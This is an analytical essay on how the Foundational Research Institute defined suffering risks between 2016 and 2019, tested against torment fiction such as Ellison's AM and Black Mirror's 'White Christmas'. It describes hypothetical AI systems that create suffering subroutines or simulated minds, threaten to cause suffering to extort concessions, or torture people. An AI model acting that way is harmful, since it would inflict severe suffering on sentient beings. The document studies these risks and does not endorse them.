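# Torment fiction in the first accounts of suffering risks, 2016 to 2019

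## The researchers, their concern and the stories they knew

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is roughly a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. The term spread from 2016 through the work of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Its researchers worried that a civilisation that settles space, or an artificial intelligence that takes its place, could create vast numbers of new minds, many of them running on computers, and that a good share of those minds might have terrible lives.

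Before 2016, novelists and screenwriters had written stories in which someone keeps minds alive, or copies them, in order to make them suffer. These stories are called torment fiction here. Some early introductions to s-risks mentioned them, but the early writings contain little evidence that the concern came from fiction. Those writings are mostly about wild animals, simulations that scientists might run and the inner workings of software, and cruelty is a small part of them.

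### Existential risk

FRI's writers explained their concern by contrast with an older one. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by their intensity, meaning how badly each of those people would fare. Probability was a third dimension, which he left off the grid. That gave six boxes:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
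|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk (x-risk) as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed these risks as global and "terminal", a term that covered permanent brain injury, a life sentence and enslavement as well as death. Under the second half of his definition, a future in which humanity survives in a ruined or stunted form is an existential disaster, just as extinction is.

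Bostrom used the name "shrieks" for futures in which an advanced successor to humanity arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. One of his examples involves an upload, or emulation, which is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. The computer reproduces the brain's processing and so, if all goes well, preserves the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. An upload could improve its own intelligence, use the gain to improve itself again, and eventually have the power to arrange the world as it liked. Bostrom remarked in a parenthesis, without elaborating, that in the worst case such a world would be worse than worthless. Elsewhere in the paper, he cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known example of a stable world order that permanently stops progress. Writers on existential risk were therefore using fiction as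 shorthand for a type of scenario years before anyone at FRI did.

Bostrom enlarged the grid in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He renamed intensity "severity" and added wider scopes, up to harms that reach all future generations. He also renamed the "terminal" column "crushing" and added a column in brackets beyond it, "hellish", for even worse fates. He did little with the new column, but FRI's writers later treated it as the natural place for their own subject.

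They also thought the category of existential risk was too broad. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition groups futures full of suffering with futures that are merely empty. They added that in practice people used "existential risk" as a synonym for extinction and forgot the quality of the future. As an example, they pointed to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which at the time described its subject as "human extinction-level risks".

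### Suffering-focused ethics

Whether the distinction is worth making depends partly on one's values. *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016) used "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. Most of these views are pluralistic, so a person can hold one and still think that happiness, knowledge or friendship matters. On all of them, even a large amount of happiness does not easily make up for severe suffering.

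Althaus and Gloor turned this into a test. Let H be the happiness that a person expects the future to contain and S the suffering. Let r be that person's exchange rate, the number of units of happiness it takes to counterbalance one unit of suffering. Making human survival more likely is then good, by that person's values, only if

H / S > r.

They compared work against extinction to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are possible futures, some wonderful and some appalling. Someone with a high r should care less about holding many tickets and more about removing the appalling outcomes from the draw. They acknowledged in a note that the test is a simplification, since some measures, such as greater global stability, would probably change both the odds of survival and the quality of the future that follows.

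Estimates of the ratio of happiness to suffering varied widely. Prominent members of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times more happiness than suffering, which the two thought far too high. Brian Tomasik, FRI's co-founder, discussed the same ratio on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. He accepted a range of 2 to 50 for anyone with ordinary exchange rates between happiness and suffering, but he thought those exchange rates insane. He wrote elsewhere that he would need thousands of years of happy life to agree to one minute of burning at the stake. That is around a billion minutes of happiness for one of burning, although the two kinds of minute are hardly the same unit.

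Tomasik used burning at the stake, a clear image of torment, to measure how bad suffering can be. He did not predict that anyone would burn people. A writer can use the stories in the same way, without predicting that their events will happen.

### The Foundational Research Institute

Tomasik, an American who studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College, put a collection of essays on utilitarianism online in 2006 and renamed it *Essays on Reducing Suffering* in 2008. He worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013 and wrote for years on Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians. *Brian Tomasik*, a biographical entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, credits him more than anyone else with establishing wild animal welfare as a field.

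On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* on Timelines. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) dates from that month. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records no expenses for that year and 28,422 dollars for 2014. Two Swiss groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, ran FRI's activities in 2015, and their successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation, then took over.

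Five other people matter for the period from 2016 to 2019. Althaus and Gloor wrote the September 2016 essay that put the term "s-risk" into circulation. Kaj Sotala was at FRI by July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute named him as a winner of one of its first AI safety grants, and he later wrote a paper with Gloor on superintelligence and s-risks. Max Daniel, who has a master's degree in mathematics from Heidelberg, introduced the subject to a wider audience in a talk in Boston in June 2017. Tobias Baumann, a former quantitative trader, published a proposal for deflecting threats against AI systems in February 2018. In 2020, he and Magnus Vinding founded a second organisation focused on s-risks, the Center for Reducing Suffering. As of 2026, Baumann and Daniel are on the Center on Long-Term Risk's board of trustees.

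FRI was the only effective altruism organisation that made s-risks its main focus. The LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk* entry lists two larger groups that had looked into ways of preventing them: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A third group, the Sentience Institute, worked on extending moral concern to animals and possible digital minds, in the hope that future societies would then be less willing to make such minds suffer.

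FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. In the announcement, it called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size and noted that British law protects the word "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020); the staff had by then moved to London. They considered more than 600 ideas for a new name and left out "suffering" because, in their experience, academics associated the word with charity work or activism on present-day problems. Britain's Charity Commission registered CLR on 7 July 2021, CLR's operations moved to the new charity at the end of that year, and the Effective Altruism Foundation closed in 2025. Everything FRI published between 2016 and 2019 is now on CLR's website under the later name, which can mislead readers about who wrote it and when.

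### Writings before 2016

The best-known early episode involving AI and torture began in July 2010, before FRI existed. A LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but failed to help build it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the topic for years, which helped make the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk".

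Tomasik's list of bad futures began as a reply on Felicifia in December 2011. Robert Wiblin, a fellow effective altruist, had asked for examples of futures that would contain a lot of suffering, and Tomasik answered with a few short sketches. He meant them to stimulate readers' imaginations, without claiming that they covered most of the probability, and he invited others to add to them. Some later introductions used fiction for roughly the same purpose, but Tomasik cited no stories in his reply.

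The sketches became an essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which Tomasik kept revising until July 2019. Its first scenario is the spread of wild animals. Humans might make other planets habitable or seed them with life, and since Tomasik thinks most wild animals have bad lives, each planet with life would add to total suffering. The second scenario is simulation. A superintelligence curious about alien life might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, and if the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated creatures would feel pain and die young as real ones do.

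Tomasik's third scenario, "suffering subroutines", came from Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future. Some computer programs learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour in response to signals that work like reward and punishment. An advanced AI might find such programs useful as components and run them in enormous numbers. If they were similar enough to the processes behind pain in animal brains, they might suffer, and an operator who cared about profit or power would have no reason to stop. Tomasik added a fourth category for scenarios nobody has thought of yet, and thought it plausible that these would outweigh the rest of the list.

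None of this requires an agent that wants anyone to suffer, and neither does Tomasik's account of the "paperclip maximiser", a stock example of an AI with one pointless goal. He thought such a machine would cause suffering even though it would replace everything, including miserable animals, with paperclips. A machine capable of taking over the planet, he argued, would also do science, experiment on sentient creatures and build large numbers of possibly sentient robots to run its mines and factories.

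Cruelty did appear in the forum version. The historical simulations it described would have included torture chambers and death camps. In an addition of March 2013, Tomasik listed sadists who might simulate torture alongside people who might simulate nature for its beauty or keep simulated pets. In 2019 the essay still had the nature lovers and the pets, but the torture chambers and the sadists were gone. Tomasik did not explain the cut, and it may just have been tidying, but it is an odd cut if scenes of torment drove the argument.

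The essay's actual argument runs on rough estimates. Tomasik put the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent (it had been 75 in March 2013), counting suffering only and leaving happiness aside. He then took up an objection: if humans stay at home, crueller aliens might settle this part of the universe instead. Suppose that colonisation under humane human values causes 0.5 units of suffering, and colonisation by aliens, or by forces on Earth that have escaped human values, causes 1 unit. Let Q be the chance that such forces win control of Earth's colonisation, and P the chance that aliens would come if humans did not. Colonisation from Earth is then the better option only if

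−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) > −1 × P.

With Q at one half, the left side is −0.75, so P has to be above 75 per cent. Tomasik found it hard to be that confident about aliens, since nobody has observed any. He admitted that other inputs could reverse the result, and this was one of his main reasons for staying unsure whether colonisation would be bad on balance.

He didn't think people who shared his values should try to stop it, because they would probably fail and turn others against them. He advised them instead to bargain with space enthusiasts, offering support, or at least no opposition, in return for safeguards against suffering. He worried that "suffering reducers" might become a despised group.

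The essay refers to almost no fiction. One of its two epigraphs is C. S. Lewis's prayer that humanity never leaves Earth to spread its wickedness elsewhere, which concerns human sin. The other reference is to a strategy game, *Total War: Rome II*. Tomasik observed that AIs at war might plan by simulating huge numbers of possible battles, much as the game's software plays out possible moves before choosing one. But simulations detailed enough to be useful, he noted, might contain minds that matter. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor wrote that this essay had "essentially coined the term" for suffering risks. If so, the idea behind the term existed by 2013 at the latest, and the essay presented it without torment fiction.

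### The stories

Six works of fiction come up in the early introductions to s-risks or in the discussion around them. The *Black Mirror* episode, *Unsong* and the television *Westworld* could not have been sources of the concern, because they all appeared after Tomasik had set out his scenarios. *Westworld* first aired a month after the 2016 essay. The works by Ellison, Le Guin and Banks came early enough to have contributed.

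Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is the clearest example of a machine that hates. AM, a computer that grew out of the Cold War powers' military systems, has killed all but five humans and has kept those five alive and tortured them for 109 years. It hates its makers because they gave it a mind but no freedom to use it. After the narrator helps kill the other four to end their suffering, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself.

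"White Christmas", a *Black Mirror* special that Charlie Brooker wrote for British television in 2014, has two strands that bear on s-risks and are easily confused. In the first, a woman named Greta pays for a digital copy of her own mind to run her household. The copy believes that it is Greta and refuses to work, so a technician named Matt makes it experience three weeks and then six months alone with nothing to do, while only moments pass outside. It then gives in and makes Greta's toast. Greta wants her breakfast made properly and Matt is doing his job, so nobody in this strand is acting out of revenge.

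The second strand concerns Joe Potter, who appears to be sharing a remote cabin with Matt at Christmas. The cabin is a simulation, and this Joe is a copy of a man in police custody. Matt is there to get him to confess to a killing. Once Joe confesses, a police officer sets the simulation to run at a thousand years a minute, with a Christmas song playing on repeat, and leaves it on for the holiday.

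In *Surface Detail* (2010), one of Iain M. Banks's novels about a spacefaring society called the Culture, some civilisations copy the minds of their dead into digital hells, partly to frighten the living into good behaviour. Others want the hells abolished, and the two sides have agreed to settle the dispute with a simulated war. Two academics enter their own species' hell to prove to the public that it exists, and only one gets out.

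Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), which has no computers in it, describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy basement room. Le Guin does not explain why. Everyone in the city learns about the child. Most come to accept the arrangement, and a few leave and do not return.

*Westworld*, the HBO series that began in October 2016 and took its premise from Michael Crichton's 1973 film, is set in a theme park full of lifelike androids. Paying guests may rape and kill them, and the staff then repair the bodies and wipe the memories for the next day's visitors. Some of the androids begin to remember. The suffering is part of a business, although many guests come for the cruelty.

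Scott Alexander's *Unsong*, a comic fantasy published online in instalments from the end of 2015 to 2017, is set in a world where the Bible and the Kabbalah are literally true. A demon runs Hell to make its inmates suffer as much as possible, and people who see a broadcast from inside it cannot go back to living as they did. One ruler, the Comet King, devotes his life to destroying Hell. Alexander's hell is supernatural and does not involve simulation or AI.

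## What counts as a suffering risk, tested on the stories

Whether any of these stories depicts a suffering risk depends on the definition, which FRI has changed. The original definition, from September 2016, compared a possible event with all the suffering in Earth's history. The current one compares it with the suffering that will probably occur in the future anyway. The suffering of AM's five prisoners and the copy of Joe Potter is far too small to meet either definition, although it would take surprisingly little to turn Potter's sentence into a suffering risk.

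### The essay of September 2016

Althaus and Gloor wrote mainly for readers who already worried about human extinction. In their essay for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, they used a numerical example to distinguish s-risks from x-risks. If an event added 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future that already contained 10³⁵ happy ones, they would class it as an s-risk but not an x-risk. In a footnote they allowed that it might be an x-risk in a weak sense, since the unhappy beings could have been happy too.

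One being in ten billion is unhappy in this example. At that rate, a planet with Earth's present population would have, on average, less than one unhappy inhabitant. But the 10²⁵ unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by more than a quadrillion to one. An s-risk of this kind could therefore occur in a future that most people would consider a great success.

Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, sorted futures along the same lines. He counted an uncontrolled AI as both an x-risk and an s-risk, an empty universe as only an x-risk, and a civilisation that relies on suffering subroutines (the miserable software components in Tomasik's list) as only an s-risk. He added that the sorting depends on what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. If a cosmic future is worth having only when it is free of severe suffering, every s-risk is also an x-risk. A later forum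 post, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, quotes CLR on a harder case, a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Calling that humanity's full potential seems to require the view that the happiness outweighs the suffering.

Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik with the term and noted that Bostrom had used "hyper-existential catastrophe". They also thanked Bostrom and Carl Shulman for helping to identify such risks. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, a November 2018 announcement of a fund for work on s-risks from AI, gives Gloor part of the credit for coining "s-risks". Both accounts could be right if Tomasik supplied the idea and the long name, and his colleagues supplied the short one.

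Most of the essay's case concerns AI that is indifferent to suffering, and here Althaus and Gloor largely followed Tomasik. They argued that such an AI, if powerful, would create minds that suffer, in its robots, factories or simulations, for even a slight benefit to its goals. Since settling space brings more resources for almost any goal, the total suffering could be enormous even if only a small share of those resources went to uses that involve it. They cited natural selection as a precedent, since it has no aims and still produced the misery of wild animals, but claimed only that this weakly supports their worry.

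In a footnote, they considered the objection that the same processes might also produce pleasure by accident, for instance through "happy subroutines". They replied first that anyone who gives suffering at least some extra weight will probably still expect the bad to outweigh the good. Their second reply was that human standards for what is valuable are demanding, so fewer arrangements of matter meet them than produce serious suffering. They asked readers to imagine a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of scattered particles, enjoying a few seconds of intense happiness. Many people would not care much about this happiness, because it isn't part of a life, but they would care if the same mind were in agony. A strict hedonist, who counts pleasure as good wherever it occurs, has no reason to accept this second reply.

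Althaus and Gloor conceded that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, at least if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they thought most of the expected happiness came from a few unlikely, extremely good futures, so the median future was less likely to be positive. They also argued that a wonderful future needs many things to go right, while avoiding the worst outcomes might be easier. They called AI work with this aim "worst-case AI safety" and urged people doing it to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction.

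Deliberate harm takes up very little of the essay. In one sentence, Althaus and Gloor described a conflict in which an indifferent side threatens to create suffering as a means of extorting concessions from a compassionate side. They mentioned sadists once, in the case for optimism, where they wrote that nearly everyone, "maybe excluding a small percentage of sadists", wants more happiness and less suffering.

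The essay mentions only one story, Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in a brief parenthesis. Althaus and Gloor compared Omelas to the better futures, which contain vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and offered no literary comparison for the worst ones. They also thought people neglect s-risks partly because the victims would often be small or unusual minds, which attract little empathy. AM's prisoners and Potter's copy illustrate that problem poorly because they are recognisably human.

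### How the definition changed

The essay's definition of s-risks has changed since 2016. It originally defined them as events that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". It now defines them as possible events that would cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. Baumann adopted the 2016 wording, and his FAQ keeps it in the section on x-risks but now has the new definition at the top. An older abstract of the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk still has "astronomical quantities of suffering".

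The essay's page gives August 2019 as the date of the last edit, but the new definition must be later than that. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reports that CLR was still using the old wording in December 2019, with a warning that it "may be updated in the near future". The essay also uses a name for the organisation that was announced only in March 2020. The undated revision has already led to a citation error in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which quotes the new "cosmically significant" wording and cites it to Althaus and Gloor in 2016.

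Complaints about the old definition helped bring about the change. When the Effective Altruism Foundation announced its fund, it said the fund's mission was to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. A commenter quoted the essay's example, which then described an event "leading to a future containing" 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The commenter called this "a pretty amazing outcome" that no one should prevent, and asked whether the fund regarded human extinction as comparatively benign.

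One of the fund's managers answered that it did not. The manager personally leaned towards that view, but said the fund would avoid actions that are slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The manager also said the team would correct the mission statement. The team had been considering narrowing "s-risk" to the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering, and the manager doubted that these included a future with ten billion happy people for every unhappy one.

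The example has changed along with the definition. Now an event creates the unhappy beings in a future that "already contains" the happy ones. Preventing that event would spare the unhappy beings without affecting anyone else, which is much harder to object to.

Gloor later explained the new definition in a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. Under the old wording, he wrote, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants "still suffer headaches every now and then" could count as an s-risk, and the label suggested that someone ought to prevent the whole utopia, which FRI did not intend. He also worried that if the term covered cases that even people focused on suffering would not prioritize, readers might decide that s-risks in general are unimportant.

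The old bar was a fixed amount of past suffering, even if nobody could measure it, whereas the new bar depends on one's forecast of the future. The new bar also counts only "action-relevant" suffering, so misery in a galaxy that nobody can ever influence does not raise it. Taken literally, the new bar can be lower than the old one. Someone who is sure that humanity will die out within a few centuries without leaving Earth expects relatively little future suffering, so a large expansion of factory farming might be significant by comparison.

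Another commenter on the fund's announcement pointed out that the new wording is ambiguous. Let D be the suffering that an event would add, p the probability of the event, and B the suffering to expect from everything else. Expected future suffering is then

B + p × D.

On one reading, the event is an s-risk if its occurrence would raise expected suffering well above this total. The increase is (1 − p) × D, which is close to zero when the event is almost certain, so even a terrible catastrophe would stop counting as an s-risk once it became inevitable. The commenter suggested comparing D itself with the total, or with B alone, and either change solves the problem.

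Even then, the label depends on unrelated events. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening and would add 1 unit of suffering, and the only other danger is a one-in-a-million chance of something that would add 1,000 units. Expected suffering is about half a unit, so the 1-unit event is clearly significant. If the chance of the 1,000-unit event rises to one in ten, expected suffering passes 100 units and the 1-unit event no longer looks significant, although nothing about it has changed. The commenter guessed that some people would find this unintuitive. It seems acceptable if the term is meant for deciding what to work on, because the larger danger has become more urgent.

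### The arithmetic

Neither definition includes a number, so comparing them with the stories requires some assumptions. The first is that a simulated mind can suffer, which DiGiovanni notes is philosophically controversial. The others are that every copy counts separately, even if two copies have identical experiences, that suffering does not fade over the years, and that a year of experience counts the same for every creature. The last assumption gives too little weight to the tortured humans, but the figures below can be adjusted for it.

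AM holds five people for 109 years, or 545 person-years. Potter's copy lives through a thousand years a minute, so if the police leave the simulation running for a day, the copy experiences 1.44 million years.

Farming offers a real quantity to compare with these. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. If each animal killed in 2020 had lived for six weeks, about the lifespan of a chicken raised for meat, their lives would add up to about 8 billion years. This is probably an underestimate, since pigs and cattle live longer.

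The old definition requires an estimate for the whole history of life on Earth. A deliberately low estimate assumes that 100 billion wild land vertebrates were alive at any time over the past 100 million years. That gives 10¹⁹ animal-years, leaving out fish, insects and everything that lived earlier.

To apply the new definition, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with the essay's 10²⁵ unhappy beings, each living for a century, and ignore all other future suffering. The expected total is 10²⁴ years of suffering. If one per cent of that counts as significant, the threshold is 10²² years. Both the probability and the one per cent are invented, and different choices could easily change the result by several orders of magnitude.

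| What the story has to match | Years of experience | Prisons like AM's | Copies of Potter, one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals killed for meat in 2020 | 8 billion | 15 million | 5,600 |
| Wild land vertebrates over 100 million years (old definition) | 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹² |
| One per cent of expected future suffering (new definition) | 10²² | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

The middle row needs two corrections. A year of Potter's sentence is surely worse than an average year in the life of a wild animal, perhaps a thousand times worse, which would divide the number of copies needed by a thousand. But under the old definition, the suffering must *vastly* exceed the historical total. If "vastly" means a thousand times, the two corrections cancel out and the answer is again about 7 trillion copies.

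A single copy of Potter would have to run for about 19 billion years to reach that bar, which is longer than the universe has existed. About 190 million copies, left on for a century, would also reach it. That is a very large number of prisoners, but a civilisation with cheap computers could hold them, and the police in the episode already have the technology. They lack only a reason to use it on that scale. (Max Daniel said something similar in 2017 about the other copy in the episode, Greta's.)

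AM is different because only its five prisoners are left alive, and nothing in the plot suggests that it copies them. The narrator's punishment at the end has no stated limit, but even a billion years of it would be only one ten-billionth of the figure in the middle row. Ellison's story describes an existential catastrophe, since humanity is nearly extinct. Under Baumann's scheme it is an x-risk but not an s-risk, like the empty universe.

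A digital hell of the kind in Banks's *Surface Detail* could qualify if it lasted long enough. Imagine a species in which 100 million people die each year. All of them go to a simulated hell that runs at normal speed, and nobody ever leaves. After T years, the inmates have together suffered for

100 million × T² / 2

years. The total grows with the square of the time because the hell keeps gaining inmates and never loses any. It reaches 10¹⁹ years after about 450,000 years. If the hell instead released each inmate after a century, it would need a billion years to get there. Running the simulation a thousand times faster would shorten the permanent version to about 14,000 years. Banks's hells belong to many civilisations, which would shorten it further.

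Le Guin's Omelas is tiny by these standards. If the city always kept one child in the basement, a thousand years would add up to a thousand child-years, and it would take 8 million such cities to match one year of farming. But Althaus and Gloor used Omelas as a comparison for a whole future, so the proportion of people who suffer matters more than the total. If the city has 10,000 inhabitants, a future with 10³⁵ people and the same proportion would contain 10³¹ miserable children, a million times the number of unhappy beings in the essay's own example. To match the proportion in that example, Omelas would need ten billion citizens for its one child.

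An Omelas on that scale would easily meet the old definition, however happy everyone else was, but whether it met the new one would depend on what other suffering one expected. The fund manager's doubt about futures with ten billion happy people for every unhappy one is also less persuasive when the ratio is ten thousand to one.

### Severity, escape and intent

Torment fiction usually combines extreme pain, no escape and someone who intends the suffering. Neither definition makes any of these a separate condition. Both concern the amount of suffering, which depends on how many minds suffer, for how long and how badly. Mild suffering can therefore add up to a large amount if enough minds experience it, which is how the headaches in Gloor's utopia became a problem. DiGiovanni narrows the idea by describing s-risks as cases in which large numbers of beings undergo "intense involuntary" suffering.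 That description excludes occasional headaches but includes Potter's sentence, given enough copies.

The absence of escape matters in the same indirect way. It makes the digital hell's total grow quickly, and it gives a single victim like Potter millions of years of suffering. But a future full of short, miserable lives would also qualify. A chicken raised for meat suffers for only a few weeks, yet farmers replace the birds so quickly that farming produces billions of years of such lives annually.

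A suffering risk does not require intent. DiGiovanni follows Baumann in dividing s-risks into three kinds: incidental, where suffering is a side effect of some other goal; agential, where an agent causes harm on purpose; and natural, where suffering happens without any agent's involvement. AM's cruelty would count as agential, because it comes from hatred, if it had enough victims. Suffering subroutines and the spread of wild animals to other planets involve no hatred, and they could be far larger.

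The stories of Ellison and Brooker lack scale. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, lists "personal disasters" separately from suffering on an astronomical scale, and the former seems a better description of what happens to Potter's copy. On Bostrom's enlarged grid, the copy's fate would be personal in scope and hellish in severity.

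## The Black Mirror example in the 2017 Boston talk

Althaus and Gloor mentioned fiction only once in 2016, in a parenthesis. Nine months later, in June 2017, Max Daniel opened a talk on s-risks with a scene from *Black Mirror*. He was speaking for FRI at EA Global Boston, a conference for effective altruists, and he aimed the talk at people new to the subject. Daniel wrote up the talk from his notes in *S-risks* (2017), and the EA Forum has a transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*. The written version contains remarks about the story that are not in the talk.

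### From Greta to a definition

Both versions start with a one-line definition of s-risks as risks of severe suffering in the far future. They then describe Greta, the digital copy whom the technician Matt breaks with months of solitary confinement that last only a few seconds for him. Daniel showed stills from the episode: the white, egg-shaped device that holds the copy, Matt behind it, and Greta herself. Another slide reproduced Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of talks, Daniel spoke again under the same title in Berlin that November, so slides with this title may not be from the Boston talk.

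The Boston audience heard the name of the series before the story began. Readers of the written version know that the story is fictional, but they learn where Daniel found it only after it ends, when he also assures them that it "did not really happen".

He cut much of the plot. He did not mention that the copy's owner in the episode is the original Greta, so his version is about an unwilling worker and the people who own her. He also left out the copy of Joe Potter, whom the police sentence to a thousand years a minute. Potter's punishment is far longer than Greta's and much closer to malice, so a speaker who wanted to warn people about cruel machines or cruel jailers would probably have chosen it.

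Daniel then called the story "quite unlikely" in Boston, and wrote in the published version that it is "virtually certain it won't happen", because any scenario with this much detail is improbable. He was interested in the broad class of scenarios that are like Greta's in the relevant ways, or worse. A class can be much more probable than any of its members. If ten thousand scenarios each have a one-in-a-million chance, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is one per cent. This arithmetic shows only that a class can be probable, and Daniel argued on other grounds later in the talk that this one is.

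Daniel then used Bostrom's grid to define s-risks. A lifetime of torture with no chance of escape is worse than a fatal car crash for the person it happens to. Daniel thought that the lives of hens in battery cages are also worse than not existing, and said this was why the conference food was largely vegan. He put s-risks in the far corner of the grid by defining them "to have the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity", so the title's claim that they are the worst existential risks is true by definition. The threshold from 2016 was vastly more suffering than in all of Earth's history. Daniel's formal wording kept this threshold but left out "vastly" and added that the suffering must be involuntary.

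He also described s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. This is hard to reconcile with "the largest possible severity", since a lifetime of torture is presumably worse than life on a factory farm. But the comparison shows that he did not think of s-risks mainly as the kind of torture in the stories.

He returned to Greta only at this point. One copy's confinement is far from cosmic in scale, so Daniel asked readers to imagine it "multiplied by many orders of magnitude", for instance across a very large population of uploads. In Boston, he also made it last longer, with Greta confined for the rest of her life and uploads across the universe sharing her fate. He offered factory farming on a galactic scale as an alternative example.

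In the episode, the copy spends a total of about 0.56 years alone, over two spells. If two billion households each bought a copy and broke it in the same way, the total would be about 1.1 billion years of confinement, roughly a seventh of the 8 billion years that farm animals lived in the estimate for 2020. Reaching the rough historical total of 10¹⁹ years would take about 18 quintillion copies. Speeding up the simulation raises the total more than selling more copies does. If six months pass for Greta in five seconds of Matt's time, the simulation runs about three million times faster than ordinary life, and about three trillion copies left alone for one year of Matt's time would reach the historical total.

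The case of the universe that is one quarter suffering also comes from the written version, and nothing like it appears in the transcript. According to a note, that section of the written version was updated in June 2019.

### The argument from probability

Daniel warned his audience against arguing that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks, an argument his own definition might seem to invite. He rejected the premise that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. A terrible risk may still not deserve anyone's time if it is too improbable, if nobody can do anything about it, or if enough people are already working on it. Greta's story gives an idea of severity, and the multiplication gives the scope, but the story doesn't show whether any of these three conditions holds.

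He claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. He expected people to find this absurd, given that nobody has yet sent humans to Mars, and he admitted that he had reacted the same way when he first met such ideas. But he distrusted the reaction, because psychologists have found that people often judge how probable an event is by how easily they can recall an example of it. They therefore tend to underestimate the probability of events that have never happened.

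The same finding is a reason to be careful with the opening of the talk, though Daniel did not say so. People who have just seen pictures of Greta in her cell can easily recall an example, so they may overestimate the chance of such events, even after hearing that this particular one will not happen.

Daniel's positive case rested on two technologies. The first was artificial sentience, meaning that something other than a biological animal could have experiences, including painful ones. He wrote that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for this in principle, and that researchers had already drawn up a roadmap for emulating a human brain. The second was superintelligent AI, which could make further technologies possible, such as space colonisation. People who worried about extinction from AI already took both technologies seriously, so he thought they needed few extra assumptions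 to worry about s-risks too. He put the burden of proof on anyone who worried about extinction from AI but dismissed s-risks.

### Accident, conflict and evil intent

Another objection was that a universe full of suffering is a very specific outcome that seems unlikely unless someone is aiming at it. Daniel partly agreed, since he thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose final goal is suffering, or that humans would intentionally create large numbers of suffering AIs. But he considered evil intent only "a tiny part of what we should be worried about", because s-risks could also come about by accident or through conflict, which he found more plausible.

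He gave two examples of accidents, neither of which resembles anything in *Black Mirror*. In one, the earliest artificial minds might be able to suffer but unable to use language, more like animals than people, and their makers might create huge numbers of them without noticing their suffering. In the other, a paperclip maximiser might cause suffering because it was useful, in simulations and worker programs much like those Tomasik had described. For instance, it might run simulations to estimate its chances of meeting aliens who could interfere.

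Daniel used the story again to illustrate the conflict route, at least in the written version of the talk. He argued that Matt "wasn't evil in the sense that he intrinsically valued Greta's suffering". Matt wanted her to obey her owner and used suffering to make her do so. More generally, when agents compete for the same resources, they may do things that leave everyone worse off and cause a great deal of suffering, even if they would all prefer none.

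Matt fits the first half of this argument better than the second. He and the copy are not rivals, since he controls her whole world and she can bargain only by refusing to work. He also shows no sign of minding her suffering much. Daniel was using "evil" in a narrow sense. Most viewers would probably call Matt cruel, and he hurts the copy on purpose. Under the later division of s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, a large-scale version of what he does would be agential, like AM's hatred. So even if evil intent is a tiny part of the problem, deliberate harm could be a larger part.

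The claim is also about likelihood, which is only one factor in expected suffering. An AI that wanted suffering would presumably produce much more of it from the same resources than one that produced it as a by-product. If the first kind were a thousand times less likely but caused a thousand times as much suffering, the two would deserve equal concern. Daniel gave no figures for the likelihood of either kind or the amount of suffering it would cause.

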